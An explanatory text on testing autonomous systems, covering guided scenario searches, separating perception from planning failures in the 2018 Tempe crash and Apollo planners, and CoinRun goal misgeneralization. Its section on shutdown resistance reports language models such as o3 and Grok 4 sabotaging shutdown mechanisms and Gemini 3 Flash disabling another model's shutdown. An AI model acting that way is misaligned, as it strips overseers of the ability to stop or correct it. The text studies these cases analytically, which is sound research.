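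For each description, the researchers asked the model for five decisions and measured the disagreement among them. They then used tree search to look for the changes that increased disagreement most. Testing all 240 descriptions for each of 20 scenes would take 24,000 answers and could cost more than $100, so they also tried smaller searches that covered about 60 descriptions per scene.

The table shows the share of visited descriptions that led to three or more different decisions out of five, based on one of the paper's measures of disagreement.

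| Model | Full search | Small search, deep | Small search, shallow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 60% | 63% | 61% |
| Dolphin | 52% | 51% | 49% |
| Qwen | 24% | 20% | 20% |

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the small searches describe each model as well as the full search does. The small searches reproduce the overall rates well, but so should a random quarter of the descriptions. In a search that focused on the worst descriptions, those descriptions would make up a much larger share than in the full search. By this measure, the small searches did not focus on them.

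Their method also differs from adaptive stress testing as Lee and colleagues defined it, because it has no probability model and treats the loss of any sensor as equally likely. It can therefore show which missing information confuses a model most, but not which confusion is most likely on the road. The researchers suggest penalising the removal of reliable sensors, which would bring the two methods closer together.

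*Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) searches for the names of objects and actions that most impair a language model's planning, whereas earlier tests replaced familiar names with arbitrary ones. Renaming doesn't change the planning problem, and a conventional planning program gives an equivalent answer whatever the names are, but a language model can use the names as hints. The problems this search finds defeat even models that are strong planners, which is evidence that the models rely on the wording. These failures don't indicate how often a model would fail with names that an ordinary user might choose.

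### What the number of failures means

Guided searches target conditions likely to cause failures, so the share of runs that fail is a poor guide to how often the system fails in use. In the simulations for the Keyport trial, the system broke a safety rule in 57% of scenarios. Most of those scenarios came from a search that favoured boundaries, and the rest were spread evenly over ranges the team had chosen, so neither group represents ordinary missions.

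Testers can sometimes correct for this if they know both how often scenarios occur naturally and how the search selected them. Take the rule used by Yang and colleagues with $\epsilon = 0.1$, and suppose the risky set makes up 1% of natural scenarios and stays fixed. In 10,000 runs, about 9,010 will come from the risky set and 990 from elsewhere. Say 901 of the risky runs fail and one of the others does. The raw failure rate is 9%. But the search ran risky scenarios 90.1 times as often as they occur naturally, and the others only a tenth as often. The corrected estimate is

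$$\frac{901 / 90.1 + 1 / 0.1}{10{,}000} = \frac{10 + 10}{10{,}000} = 0.2\%$$

Half of this estimate comes from the single failure outside the risky set. If that run had succeeded, the estimate would have been 0.1%, so the tester needs many more ordinary runs before relying on the estimate. The Range Adversarial Planning Tool has no model of how often scenarios occur, so testers can't make even this correction to its results.

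A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret. If a system passes 3,000 scenarios drawn at random from natural conditions, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 0.1%. The same number of passes in a guided search doesn't justify that conclusion, because the search may have concentrated on the wrong scenarios.

A search is also limited to the scenario space that the tester chose. At Keyport, the simulation calculated the current from the start time and tidal data. No scenario combined a given start time with the current that the vehicle actually met at that time, so running more simulations would still have put the boundaries in the wrong place.

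## Telling a perception failure from a planning failure

A boundary pair can show that a small change to a scenario made a delivery robot hit a pedestrian it had avoided before. It doesn't show whether the robot failed to detect her or detected her and responded badly. An engineer who repairs the wrong step may leave the robot as dangerous as before.

### Four kinds of failure

Sparrow and colleagues divide failures more finely than that. The table applies their distinctions to a robot that pulls out in front of a cyclist.

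| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed perception | The world model contradicts ground truth | The robot records the cyclist as a lamp post |
| Incomplete world model | Every entry is true, but the entries are not enough for a good decision | It records the cyclist's position but has no entry for speed |
| Poor reasoning | The entries are adequate, but the system draws a wrong conclusion from them | It works out that the cyclist will pass behind it |
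| Bad choice | The system understands the situation but selects an action that conflicts with its mission's goals and priorities | It predicts a collision and pulls out anyway to save time |

Poor reasoning and bad choices are both planning failures.

An incomplete world model is easy to overlook, because a tester who compares each entry with ground truth will find nothing wrong. Sparrow and colleagues describe a car that decides how to brake using only feedback about its wheels' grip. On ice, it might brake much better if it also stored the temperature, the recent weather or the type of road surface. An entry can also be too coarse. Knowing that it rained in the past week is less useful than knowing that it has been raining for half an hour. Better planning software can't make up for missing information, and the repair may require a new sensor.

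A tester can look for such gaps by changing the environment. Let $m(s)$ be the contents of the world model in scenario $s$, and let $A(s)$ be the set of acceptable decisions. If the tester finds two scenarios where

$$m(s_1) = m(s_2) \quad \text{and} \quad A(s_1) \cap A(s_2) = \varnothing$$

then any planner that always makes the same decision from the same entries must fail in at least one of them. An icy road and a dry road could be such a pair. However, a car that brakes early everywhere would be safe on both, so the argument works only if the tester counts needless early braking as unacceptable.

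Even after locating the faulty step, an engineer may not know what to repair. Sparrow and colleagues describe an image classifier whose training pictures of cats show only house cats and tigers. It will probably do badly with cougars. Its code and design contain no errors, so the engineer would need to change the training data.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Sparrow and colleagues published their paper three months later, while the investigation was still going on. Early reports suggested that the car had detected the woman but had taken no evasive action. The paper offered four possible reasons, which it called purely speculative:

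- Perception had mistaken her for something harmless, such as a plastic bag.
- Perception had misjudged where she was in relation to the road.
- The software had reasoned that she would be out of the way in time.
- The software had identified the hazard but left the response to the human driver, because so many of its alarms were false.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later obtained the car's recordings. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes what the software recorded as the car approached at about 44 mph.

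| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
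| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The software predicted an object's path from its tracking history (the positions where it had already been detected) and the usual goal of objects in its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, had the goal of continuing along that lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software disregarded the tracking history, so it had no basis for calculating the object's movement and usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. If the classification stayed the same long enough to build up some history again, the software combined that history with the goal of a vehicle or a cyclist and predicted travel along the lane. Uber's engineers had not included crossing the road away from a crosswalk among the possible goals.

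Misclassification therefore explains only part of the failure. The software needed the object's earlier positions to predict that it would enter the car's lane, whether it was a bicycle or a pedestrian. The sensors had supplied those positions, but the software had set them aside. In the terms Sparrow and colleagues use, the wrong labels were flawed perception, the missing history made the world model incomplete, and the predicted path along the lane was poor reasoning.

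What the software did in the last 1.2 seconds comes closest to a bad choice. It had planned to steer around the object, but this was no longer possible, and its world model now contained an object on a collision course. A rule then blocked braking for one second. Uber had added the rule because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, and it expected the human operator to take over in an emergency. After that second, the software could brake hard only if this would prevent the collision altogether. It calculated that hard braking would not, so it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

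A rough calculation suggests that the limits on braking mattered more than the one-second delay. When the delay began, the car was travelling at 43 mph (19.3 metres per second) and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s², but it could increase its braking by only 5 m/s² per second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach that maximum. Within those limits, the car would have hit her at more than 30 mph even if it had started braking at once. Police calculated that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. At that rate it would have needed about 21 metres to stop, so it might just have avoided her if the brakes had reached full force instantly.

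The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was that the operator, distracted by her phone, failed to watch the road. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors.

Three of the four guesses were partly right. The software did misclassify the woman, though not as something like a plastic bag. It also wrongly predicted that she would stay out of the car's path, not that she would finish crossing before the car arrived. The fourth guess describes the braking delay well. The NTSB's timeline doesn't support the second guess, since it lists no error in her measured position. None of the guesses included the discarded tracking history, which nobody could have inferred from watching the car.

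Volvo and Uber each recreated the crash in simulation. Volvo, which made the car, tested its own emergency braking system, which was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. In simulations that assumed ideal sensors, the system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo's test changed the planner as well as the perception, so it doesn't show what Uber's planner would have done with better information.

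Uber simulated the crash with a version of its software from September 2018, which classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. Uber's changes after the crash included keeping the tracking history, allowing for people who cross away from a crosswalk, and removing the braking delay. Because the simulation tested the new version as a whole, it can't show which change prevented the crash. Uber would have had to add the changes separately to find out.

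### Replacing perception with ground truth

A tester can separate perception from planning by controlling what information the planner receives. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, write the action of a module-based system at time $t$ as

$$a_t = \pi(f(s_t))$$

where $s_t$ is the true state of the scene, $f$ is perception and $\pi$ is the planner. The tester can then use substitution to find out what a failure depends on.

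1. Run the changed scenario with the complete system. Record the true state, the output of perception and the action at every time step.
2. Repeat the changed scenario, but give the planner ground truth, so that $a_t = \pi(s_t)$. If the failure disappears, it depended on a perception error. If it remains, the planner fails even with correct information.
3. Return to the unchanged scenario and give the planner the perception errors recorded in step 1. If the system fails, those errors can cause the failure without the changed surroundings.
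4. Run the unchanged scenario with ground truth, as a baseline.

In step 2, the tester should give the planner only what the sensors could have detected. A planner that receives the position of a child hidden behind a parked van will avoid accidents that it couldn't have avoided with any real perception software. The tester also has to supply the data in the form the planner requires. For example, some planners use perception's uncertainty estimates, which ground truth doesn't include.

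In step 3, the tester has to copy the errors instead of the raw output. If perception placed a pedestrian half a metre too far to the left, the tester shifts her true position in the unchanged scenario half a metre to the left. But the system may take a different route, so the recorded errors may no longer be realistic. For example, a robot that comes closer to the pedestrian would probably locate her more accurately.

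A perception error model helps with this problem. It is a statistical model, fitted to real perception outputs, that estimates how likely each perceived scene is for a given true scene. The tester can draw new errors from it as the robot moves. The model needs data from the conditions being tested, because one fitted only to daytime recordings has no information about errors at dusk.

Suppose a tester compares a dry street by day with a wet street at dusk. The dim light causes perception errors, and the wet ground lengthens the robot's braking distance. The counts below are invented, and each is out of 1,000 runs.

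| | Planner receives ground truth | Planner receives the dusk perception errors |
|---|---|---|
| Dry street by day | 10 failures | 40 failures |
| Wet street at dusk | 20 failures | 100 failures |

With both the wet street and the perception errors, the system fails 90 more times than at baseline. Giving the planner ground truth on the wet street prevents 80 of these failures (89%). Keeping the perception errors but returning to the dry street prevents 60 (67%). The two shares add up to 156%.

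The tester could also start from the baseline and add one problem at a time. Perception errors alone add 30 of the 90 failures (33%) and the wet street alone adds 10 (11%), only 44% in total. The other 50 failures occur only when late detection coincides with a long braking distance. Removing either problem prevents them, so the tester counts them twice when removing one problem at a time and misses them when adding one at a time.

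Averaging the two methods attributes 55 failures to perception and 35 to the street, which adds up to the total of 90. But this split is a convention and doesn't predict how many failures a repair would prevent. Perfect perception would prevent 80, and a planner that fully allowed for the wet ground might prevent about 60. These two figures can't be added, because some failures would be prevented by either repair.

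### High perception scores and broken driving rules

Developers usually judge perception software by comparing its output with labelled recordings. One common measure, the nuScenes detection score, combines how reliably the software finds objects with how accurately it places and describes them. In 2023, Sadeghi and colleagues looked for perception errors that would leave such scores high but still make a planner cause a collision.

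The experiments used two planners in five simulated driving scenarios. The search first ran the planner on ground truth, then removed one vehicle at a time from the planner's input to find which vehicles caused a collision when missing. Bisection shortened each disappearance as far as possible without preventing the collision. Finally, a random search restored some of the missing detections and added small errors in position and direction. It kept a change only if the perception score rose and the collision still happened.

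Most of the resulting sets of errors scored higher than 99% of a leading detector's results on real recordings. In a left turn across traffic, the planner caused a collision after perception missed the other vehicle once in 390 detections and misplaced it by an average of 6 centimetres, which scored 0.98 out of 1. When the planner was following a car along a lane, a collision took much larger errors, with 148 missed detections out of 475 and a score of 0.81.

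Sadeghi and colleagues had already adjusted the system until it had no collisions in 100 random draws of typical errors per scenario. Even so, the true collision rate could be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence). However, small random changes to the harmful errors often prevented the collision, so each exact combination of errors may be rare. The researchers could not estimate how common harmful combinations are overall.

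The score can be misleading because it averages over a whole run, whereas a collision can depend on a few moments. Many of the harmful errors occurred when the two vehicles were close. Blame is hard to assign in such a case because perception did well by its own measure and the planner acted on almost correct information. Sparrow and colleagues recommend first finding out which errors cause trouble for the later steps, then checking whether perception makes them. A developer who did this would give more weight to missing a vehicle just before a turn than to missing one far down the road.

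### Testing the planner

Step 2 of the substitution method is also useful on its own, because if a planner fails with accurate information, no improvement to perception will fix that failure.

*Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) used this approach to find planners that were too cautious. Its program, PlanFuzz, gave planners descriptions of harmless objects, such as cardboard boxes beside the road, and searched for cases where the car gave up what it was doing. Ordinary driving rules determined the expected response. For example, a car should continue along its lane if every stationary object is outside the lane.

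One flaw in Baidu Apollo came down to simple arithmetic. The planner kept 0.4 metres away from every stationary object, wherever the object was. On a lane 2.7 metres wide with a box just outside each edge, this left

$$2.7 - 2 \times 0.4 = 1.9 \text{ metres}$$

Apollo's default car was 2.11 metres wide, so the planner treated the empty lane as blocked. On a single-lane road, the car would stop permanently. This is poor reasoning by Sparrow and colleagues' definitions, because the planner had the correct positions but interpreted them wrongly.

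Wan and colleagues found nine flaws of this sort in three planners from Apollo and Autoware, seven of which could cause a permanent stop. They reproduced three of the flaws in more complete tests, using simulation and recordings from real vehicles.

They also describe a video in which traffic cones held up a Waymo car for more than ten minutes, although the cones weren't blocking the road. The display inside the car showed the surroundings correctly, so they consider a planning flaw highly likely. But a display is weaker evidence than a log, because it may leave out information that the planner used, such as a prediction that an object is about to move.

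Kim, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SafePlanner*, also set out to test Apollo's planner, but they ran the complete driving system in a simulator. They studied the planner's code to find which situations it distinguishes, such as following a lane or stopping at a stop sign, then generated tests that moved the car from one situation to another while a second vehicle drove nearby. They recorded 520 hazardous behaviours in 20,635 tests and traced them by hand to 15 causes.

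In one case, the car had to cross several lanes to reach its destination. The planner allowed a lane change only if the centres of the two lanes were no more than 3.8 metres apart (the 3.5-metre lane width plus a 0.3-metre margin). The measured distance was 3.88 metres, so the planner ruled out the lane change without notifying anyone, and the car could not complete its route.

Kim and colleagues patched four of the 15 causes, which accounted for 186 of the 520 hazardous behaviours. The problems disappeared, and the researchers saw no side effects. This is better evidence for those four diagnoses than the logs alone, because changing the suspected cause changed the behaviour. The researchers did not test the other 11 diagnoses this way.

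Even when a patch works, it may not settle which module was at fault. In another case from Kim and colleagues, Apollo collided with a stationary vehicle that perception had not detected reliably until it was about 20 metres away. The car could have stopped in about 6.5 metres, but the software that smooths its movements for comfort prevented full braking. Kim and colleagues classify this as a planning error, which is reasonable because the car still had room to stop. But earlier detection might also have prevented the crash, in which case it would have counted as a perception failure in a ground-truth test.

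### Measuring errors at every step

A tester can measure how far each step's output departs from ground truth as the environment gets worse, instead of replacing one step's output. Carruth, Goodin and colleagues did this in *Measuring the Influence of Environmental Factors on Obstacle Detection and Avoidance*, with an off-road vehicle that had to drive round an obstacle and return to its course.

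One study began with 3,000 simulated runs that varied rain, dust and several kinds of sensor error. It kept planning and control the same and compared three perception systems, two using lidar and one using a pair of cameras. For each run, it measured the errors in the sensor's picture of the scene, the vehicle's estimate of its own position, its map of obstacles, and its path. The vehicle failed in 6.5% of all runs. All three systems did worse in heavier rain, and the camera system's performance dropped the most.

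Carruth and colleagues found that errors in the sensor picture were only weakly related to errors in the map, while errors in the vehicle's estimated position had a clearer effect on the map. They concluded that the errors in individual steps did not predict well whether the vehicle would fail. This fits the results of Sadeghi and colleagues, since an average error doesn't show when the error occurred or whether it affected a decision.

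The next experiment compared three planners using the same lidar-based perception system in 32,400 simulated runs, with different speeds, surfaces and obstacle widths. At low speeds, two of the planners hit the obstacle much more often than the third. The obstacle stood in the middle of the course, so going left or right was equally good, and these two planners sometimes delayed the choice until it was too late. The third had a penalty for switching sides, which made it choose earlier. Comparing the planners with perception held fixed revealed a planning problem that would not have been visible in the total number of failures.

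Even when the perception software is the same, its output differs between planners, because each planner takes the vehicle along a different route and so gives the sensors a different view of the obstacle. Carruth and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why the obstacle's width affected the planners differently. A planner can therefore cause perception errors by steering towards a bad viewpoint. A tester could check for this by giving all three planners ground truth and seeing whether the differences remained.

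In 200 physical test runs on a gravel road, most failures came from the vehicle's system for working out its own position and direction. Its two satellite receivers sometimes calculated the wrong heading at the start of a run, and the vehicle drove off course. The matching simulations had no failures because they did not reproduce this fault. A tester who looked only for errors in detecting the obstacle or planning a route around it would have missed the main problem.

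### When one network does everything

An end-to-end network may have no point at which a tester can replace perception's output with ground truth. Testers can use three other sources of evidence about what happens inside the network, but they need to test whether each is relevant to the network's action.

Some networks produce intermediate outputs, such as a list of detected objects, alongside their steering commands. If the car hits a pedestrian missing from the list, this strongly suggests a perception failure but doesn't prove one, because the network may calculate the list on a separate branch that has no influence on the steering. A tester can check this by altering the network's internal representation of the detected objects and watching whether the steering changes. If the tester can't alter it, it remains uncertain whether the list reflects the information used for steering.

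A probe is a simple model that tries to read a fact from the network's activations, the numbers that it passes from one layer to the next. To find out whether a layer contains the distance to the nearest pedestrian, the tester records its activations $h$ in many scenes where the distance is known and fits

$$\hat{d} = w \cdot h + b$$

If the estimate $\hat{d}$ is accurate in new scenes, the layer contains information about the distance, but the network may not use it to drive. To test this, the tester can change $h$ so that the probe outputs a shorter distance. If the car then brakes, its driving probably depends on that information. The tester should also try random changes to $h$ of the same size, since any large disturbance might affect the driving.

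Testers can also copy activations between runs, which is the nearest equivalent to ground-truth substitution. Suppose a delivery robot stops for a shadow. The tester records a layer's activations in a run without the shadow, then inserts some of them into a run with the shadow. If the robot now continues, those activations differ between the two runs in a way that affects whether it stops. That difference may still reflect both what the robot detected and what it was about to do.

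Some driving and robot models also write out their reasons before they act. If a model writes that it is slowing down for a cyclist, the tester can remove the cyclist and run the scenario again. If the car slows as much as before and the model now gives a nearby junction as its reason, the cyclist was not necessary for the decision. The tester can also edit the written reason without changing the scene. If replacing "the cyclist is crossing" with "the cyclist has stopped" does not change the car's path, the text probably had little influence on it.

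A correct diagnosis also doesn't guarantee a suitable response. In Singh and colleagues' experiment with command-line agents, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 noticed trouble about equally often, but Grok revised its strategy much less often.

Perception and planning are arguably not separate in end-to-end networks. Developers train the whole network to produce good actions, so it may learn to detect only what affects those actions, with no layer where perception ends. Sparrow and colleagues concede this for some AI methods and say they keep the division for illustration. The lack of a clear boundary is a good reason not to report that an end-to-end network had, say, 70% perception failures. Even in module-based systems, the shares of perception and planning failures need not add up to 100%.

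But a tester can still test which changes to a scene correct the action. Suppose a car with an end-to-end network passes too close to a pedestrian in dark clothing on a narrow street. The tester could put her in light clothing, which makes her easier to see but doesn't change what the car should do. In another run, the tester could keep the dark clothing and widen the street, which makes it easier to pass her safely. If only the light clothing helps, the failure depends on how visible she is. If only the wider street helps, the difficulty more likely lies in choosing a path. The repair may be further training in either case, but the engineer would collect more scenes with poorly visible pedestrians in the first case and more with narrow streets in the second.

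## What changed environments can show about how a system decides

In 1879 the French naturalist Henri Fabre described how a digger wasp stores food for her young. She paralyses a cricket, leaves it at the entrance to her burrow, goes inside for a moment, comes out and drags it in. While one wasp was inside, Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away. She brought it back to the entrance and went in alone again. He moved the cricket forty times, and she never dragged it straight in.

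The story became a standard example in cognitive science of behaviour that looks intelligent but follows a fixed routine. Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced it to its sources and found that the results had been mixed from the start. Fabre tried a second colony, where after a few moves the wasps dragged the cricket straight in. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham saw a wasp do the same after four moves. In a larger study from 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps up to 15 times each. Twelve went back inside every time, ten broke the pattern, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons.

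Even the behavior of the twelve persistent wasps fits several explanations. The cricket at the entrance may trigger a fixed routine, or the wasp may be checking for parasites. In some species, she turns round inside the burrow so she can pull the prey in. Brockmann thought repositioning the prey stops it from getting stuck. The wasp would go in again under any of these explanations, so moving the cricket a sixteenth time can't distinguish between them.

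In 1959 Walter Teschner tested a wasp species in which some individuals turn round inside the burrow and others turn above ground. Both groups repeated the visit to the burrow, three or four times at most. The wasps that turn above ground don't need the visit for turning, so turning can't be the only reason for it. Around 1940, the biologist Baerends and his future wife studied a related species that visits its nest before hunting. They gave the wasps plaster nests and changed the number of caterpillars inside. The wasps adjusted how much food they brought, which they would not have done if the visit were an empty routine.

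### Changes that separate rival explanations

Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) point out in *Trustworthy Autonomy* that the ground usually rises at the edge of a road, because of a kerb or a bank. A driverless car trained there may stay on the road perfectly by detecting the rise, but then drive off a cliff, where there is none. Another car might recognise the road by its surface. The two would behave identically on ordinary streets, so a tester watching them there couldn't tell which cue each car was using.

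A useful test is a scenario $s$ in which two explanations, $H_1$ and $H_2$, predict different actions. After the tester observes action $a$, Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid a, s)}{P(H_2 \mid a, s)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(a \mid H_1, s)}{P(a \mid H_2, s)}$$

Suppose the chances of staying on the road are as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Street | If the car detects the rise | If the car recognises the surface |
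|---|---|---|
| Raised kerb | 99% | 99% |
| Flush edge | 10% | 95% |

A thousand runs beside a raised kerb don't change the odds that the car relies on the kerb's height, because the likelihood ratio is 1 for each run. If the car leaves the road in a single run with a flush edge, those odds increase by a factor of 90/5, or 18.

The calculation ranks only the explanations that the tester has listed. The car might instead be following the painted line, and testing that would require a street without one. The tester also has to state what each explanation predicts before the run, because an explanation like "the car is being cautious" can fit almost anything the car does.

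### CoinRun: what had the agent learned to pursue?

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play it on 100,000 generated levels. The network received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else.

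During training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. An agent would therefore have earned the reward whether it headed for the coin, headed for the wall or kept moving right. The researchers then changed the levels.

| Level | Prediction: go to the coin | Prediction: go to the wall | Prediction: keep moving right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end | Reaches the end | Reaches the end | Reaches the end | Reached the end reliably |
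| Coin elsewhere | Goes to the coin | Reaches the end | Reaches the end | Usually ignored the coin and reached the end |
| End wall that lets the agent through | Goes to the coin | Stays at or returns to the wall | Goes through | Went through in all 114 cases |

Moving the coin produced evidence against the first explanation, and making the wall permeable helped distinguish between the other two. The agent did not stay at the permeable wall in any of the 114 trials, so a tester can be 95% confident that it would stay at such a wall less than 2.6% of the time, at least in similar levels.

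The agent's training used an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from different stages of the levels. Its estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the wall was permeable, the estimate peaked just in front of it, but the actor kept the agent moving through it. The goal of reaching the wall fits the critic's estimates fairly well, while the goal of moving right fits the actor's moves, so a tester looking for a single goal would reach different conclusions depending on which component they examined.

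Moving the coin showed that the agent's route depended much more on the direction of the level's end than on the coin. It didn't show whether the agent failed to detect the coin or detected it and gave it no weight, though probing the network's activations might. The coin may still have had some influence, because the agent missed it slightly less often than the researchers calculated for an agent that couldn't see it. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an advantage of 3.63% for its own standard agent and suggests that the agent may just have been good at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

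Networks of this kind can learn to pursue the coin. When Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reported that an agent could find coins anywhere after training on levels where they were spread over the last fifth. But these agents were newly trained, so these results tell us little about what the original network had detected.

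It is also possible that the original agent had no goal. A program that presses "right" and jumps whenever something is in the way would pass the same tests. Langosco and colleagues proposed telling the two apart by comparing how probable the recorded path is under a range of goal-seeking programs and under a range of simple rules for reacting to the next square. In a small grid world, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path towards the goal's old position came from a goal-seeking program. But the researchers had constructed that path themselves, so this tested the formula, not the CoinRun agent. They say the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

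A simple further test would be to mirror the levels, so that the agent starts at the right and the coin lies at the left. An agent that habitually presses "right" would get stuck, whereas one that seeks the far end should go left. If the agent got stuck, the tester would still have to rule out that the unfamiliar mirrored images had caused the failure.

The same researchers also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases. The training reward did not distinguish colour from shape, so only a test that separated them could show which one the agent relied on.

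### Why language models resisted shutdown

In 2025 the research group Palisade gave language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. Some models, notably OpenAI's o3, sabotaged the shutdown mechanism. This may have been self-preservation, or it may have resulted from conflicting instructions, because Palisade had told the models both to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown, without saying which took priority.

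Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a test designed to distinguish between the two explanations. The researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of five versions of the situation. They counted a run as compliant only if the model's very next action was to ask for the next problem, which triggered the shutdown.

| Version | Compliant runs |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
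| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that allowing shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| The same, and told that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown only after the task is finished | 100% |

If the model had a strong drive for self-preservation, it should have resisted in the last three versions, especially when it faced being wiped. If it was uncertain about priorities, it should have complied in all three, and it did. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in these versions, over 500 runs each.

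The 93% of runs counted as non-compliant in the first row were not all sabotage, because submitting the answers early, saving them or reading a file also counted. Some of the improvement from 84% to 100% may have come from a second change the researchers made when they set the priority. They also told the model to keep asking for problems, because it had sometimes tried to accept the shutdown by doing nothing.

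Full compliance doesn't prove that the model had no preference for staying on, because a clear instruction could outweigh a weak preference. Google DeepMind accepts this. A commenter below the report raises a more serious objection. The model may have reasoned that it couldn't finish the problems if it was switched off. That is a reason to resist shutdown during any task, and many researchers worry about this reasoning in more capable systems. On this view, the clearer instructions outweighed the reasoning without removing it. The reply is that protecting one assigned task is much easier to control than a drive to survive that persists across tasks.

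Both positions fit all five rows of the table, including the last, where there was no unfinished task to protect. Another commenter suggests a test that could help: training a goal into a model instead of stating it in the instructions. If the model then resisted shutdown with no conflicting instructions, ambiguity would no longer adequately explain the resistance.

Ambiguous instructions explain resistance less well in some other models. Palisade tried increasingly strict wordings, the strictest of which gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that clearer wording reduced resistance in OpenAI's reasoning models but often didn't end it. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, resistance by xAI's Grok 4 rose from 93% to 97% under stricter wording, which is hard to attribute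 to unclear priorities. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wordings in its own set-up and found that they worked less well than the ones it had written, so the exact words seem to matter a lot.

The position of the instructions matters too. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. The models were less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. It isn't obvious that either a survival drive or confusion about priorities would produce this difference.

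Later experiments give another reason not to apply one explanation to every case. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports a Google DeepMind finding that self-protective sabotage fell to almost nothing when prompts did not stress the importance of a goal. It also reports experiments by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown mechanism. Those prompts did not stress a goal's importance either, so such emphasis can't explain that behaviour.

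### Recovering a reward function by choosing environments

In each of these experiments, researchers compared a few explanations they had thought of. Mathematicians have also studied what a tester could in principle learn about a system with enough freedom to change its environment.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) considers an agent whose reward function assigns a number $R(s)$ to every state $s$ the agent can be in. In this and the next results, a state is a situation such as standing on a particular square. The agent acts to collect as much reward as possible, with later rewards counting for less. The tester wants to find $R$ from the agent's behaviour.

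Testing a system in one environment is rarely enough to show how it decides. In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square $x$, which runs through another square, $y$. The agent might value only $x$, or it might also value $y$ a little. The tester can move the walls to find out whether the agent goes to $y$ for its own sake, and how much further away $x$ has to be before the agent chooses $y$ instead.

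If the tester can make any action lead anywhere, with any probability, a short procedure finds the whole reward function.

1. Offer the agent choices between pairs of states. Each experiment can test many pairs at once and halves the number of candidates for the best state. Find the worst state in the same way.
2. For every other state $s$, offer a choice between staying in $s$ and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best with probability $1-\alpha$. Adjust $\alpha$ by bisection until the agent is indifferent.

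If the worst state has reward 0 and the best has reward 1, the agent is indifferent when

$$R(s) = 1 - \alpha$$

An agent that takes the gamble at $\alpha = 0.25$ and refuses it at $\alpha = 0.35$ must have a reward for $s$ between 0.65 and 0.75. The tester can run this bisection for all states in parallel, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 100 states and a precision of 0.01, about 21 experiments are enough: seven for the best state, seven for the worst and seven for the gambles.

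Some ambiguity about an agent's rewards always remains. Part of it is harmless, because multiplying every reward by ten or adding five to each changes no decision. An agent that values every state equally may do anything, so it can behave like an agent with preferences.

The premises are much harder to meet than the required number of experiments. The agent has to act optimally in every environment, including ones it has never encountered. If glare stops a delivery robot from finding the way to a sunny courtyard, someone using the procedure will conclude that the robot doesn't value the courtyard. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, relax this premise by studying agents whose choices include a specified kind of randomness, so that they favour better actions but don't always take the best one. That doesn't describe a robot that fails whenever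 the sun is low.

The agent must also keep the same reward function throughout. Many language models get their task from the prompt, so a tester who rewrites the prompt may change the goal as well as the situation. Amin and Singh's basic version assumes that the tester sees what the agent would do in every state, but a single run shows only the states the agent visits.

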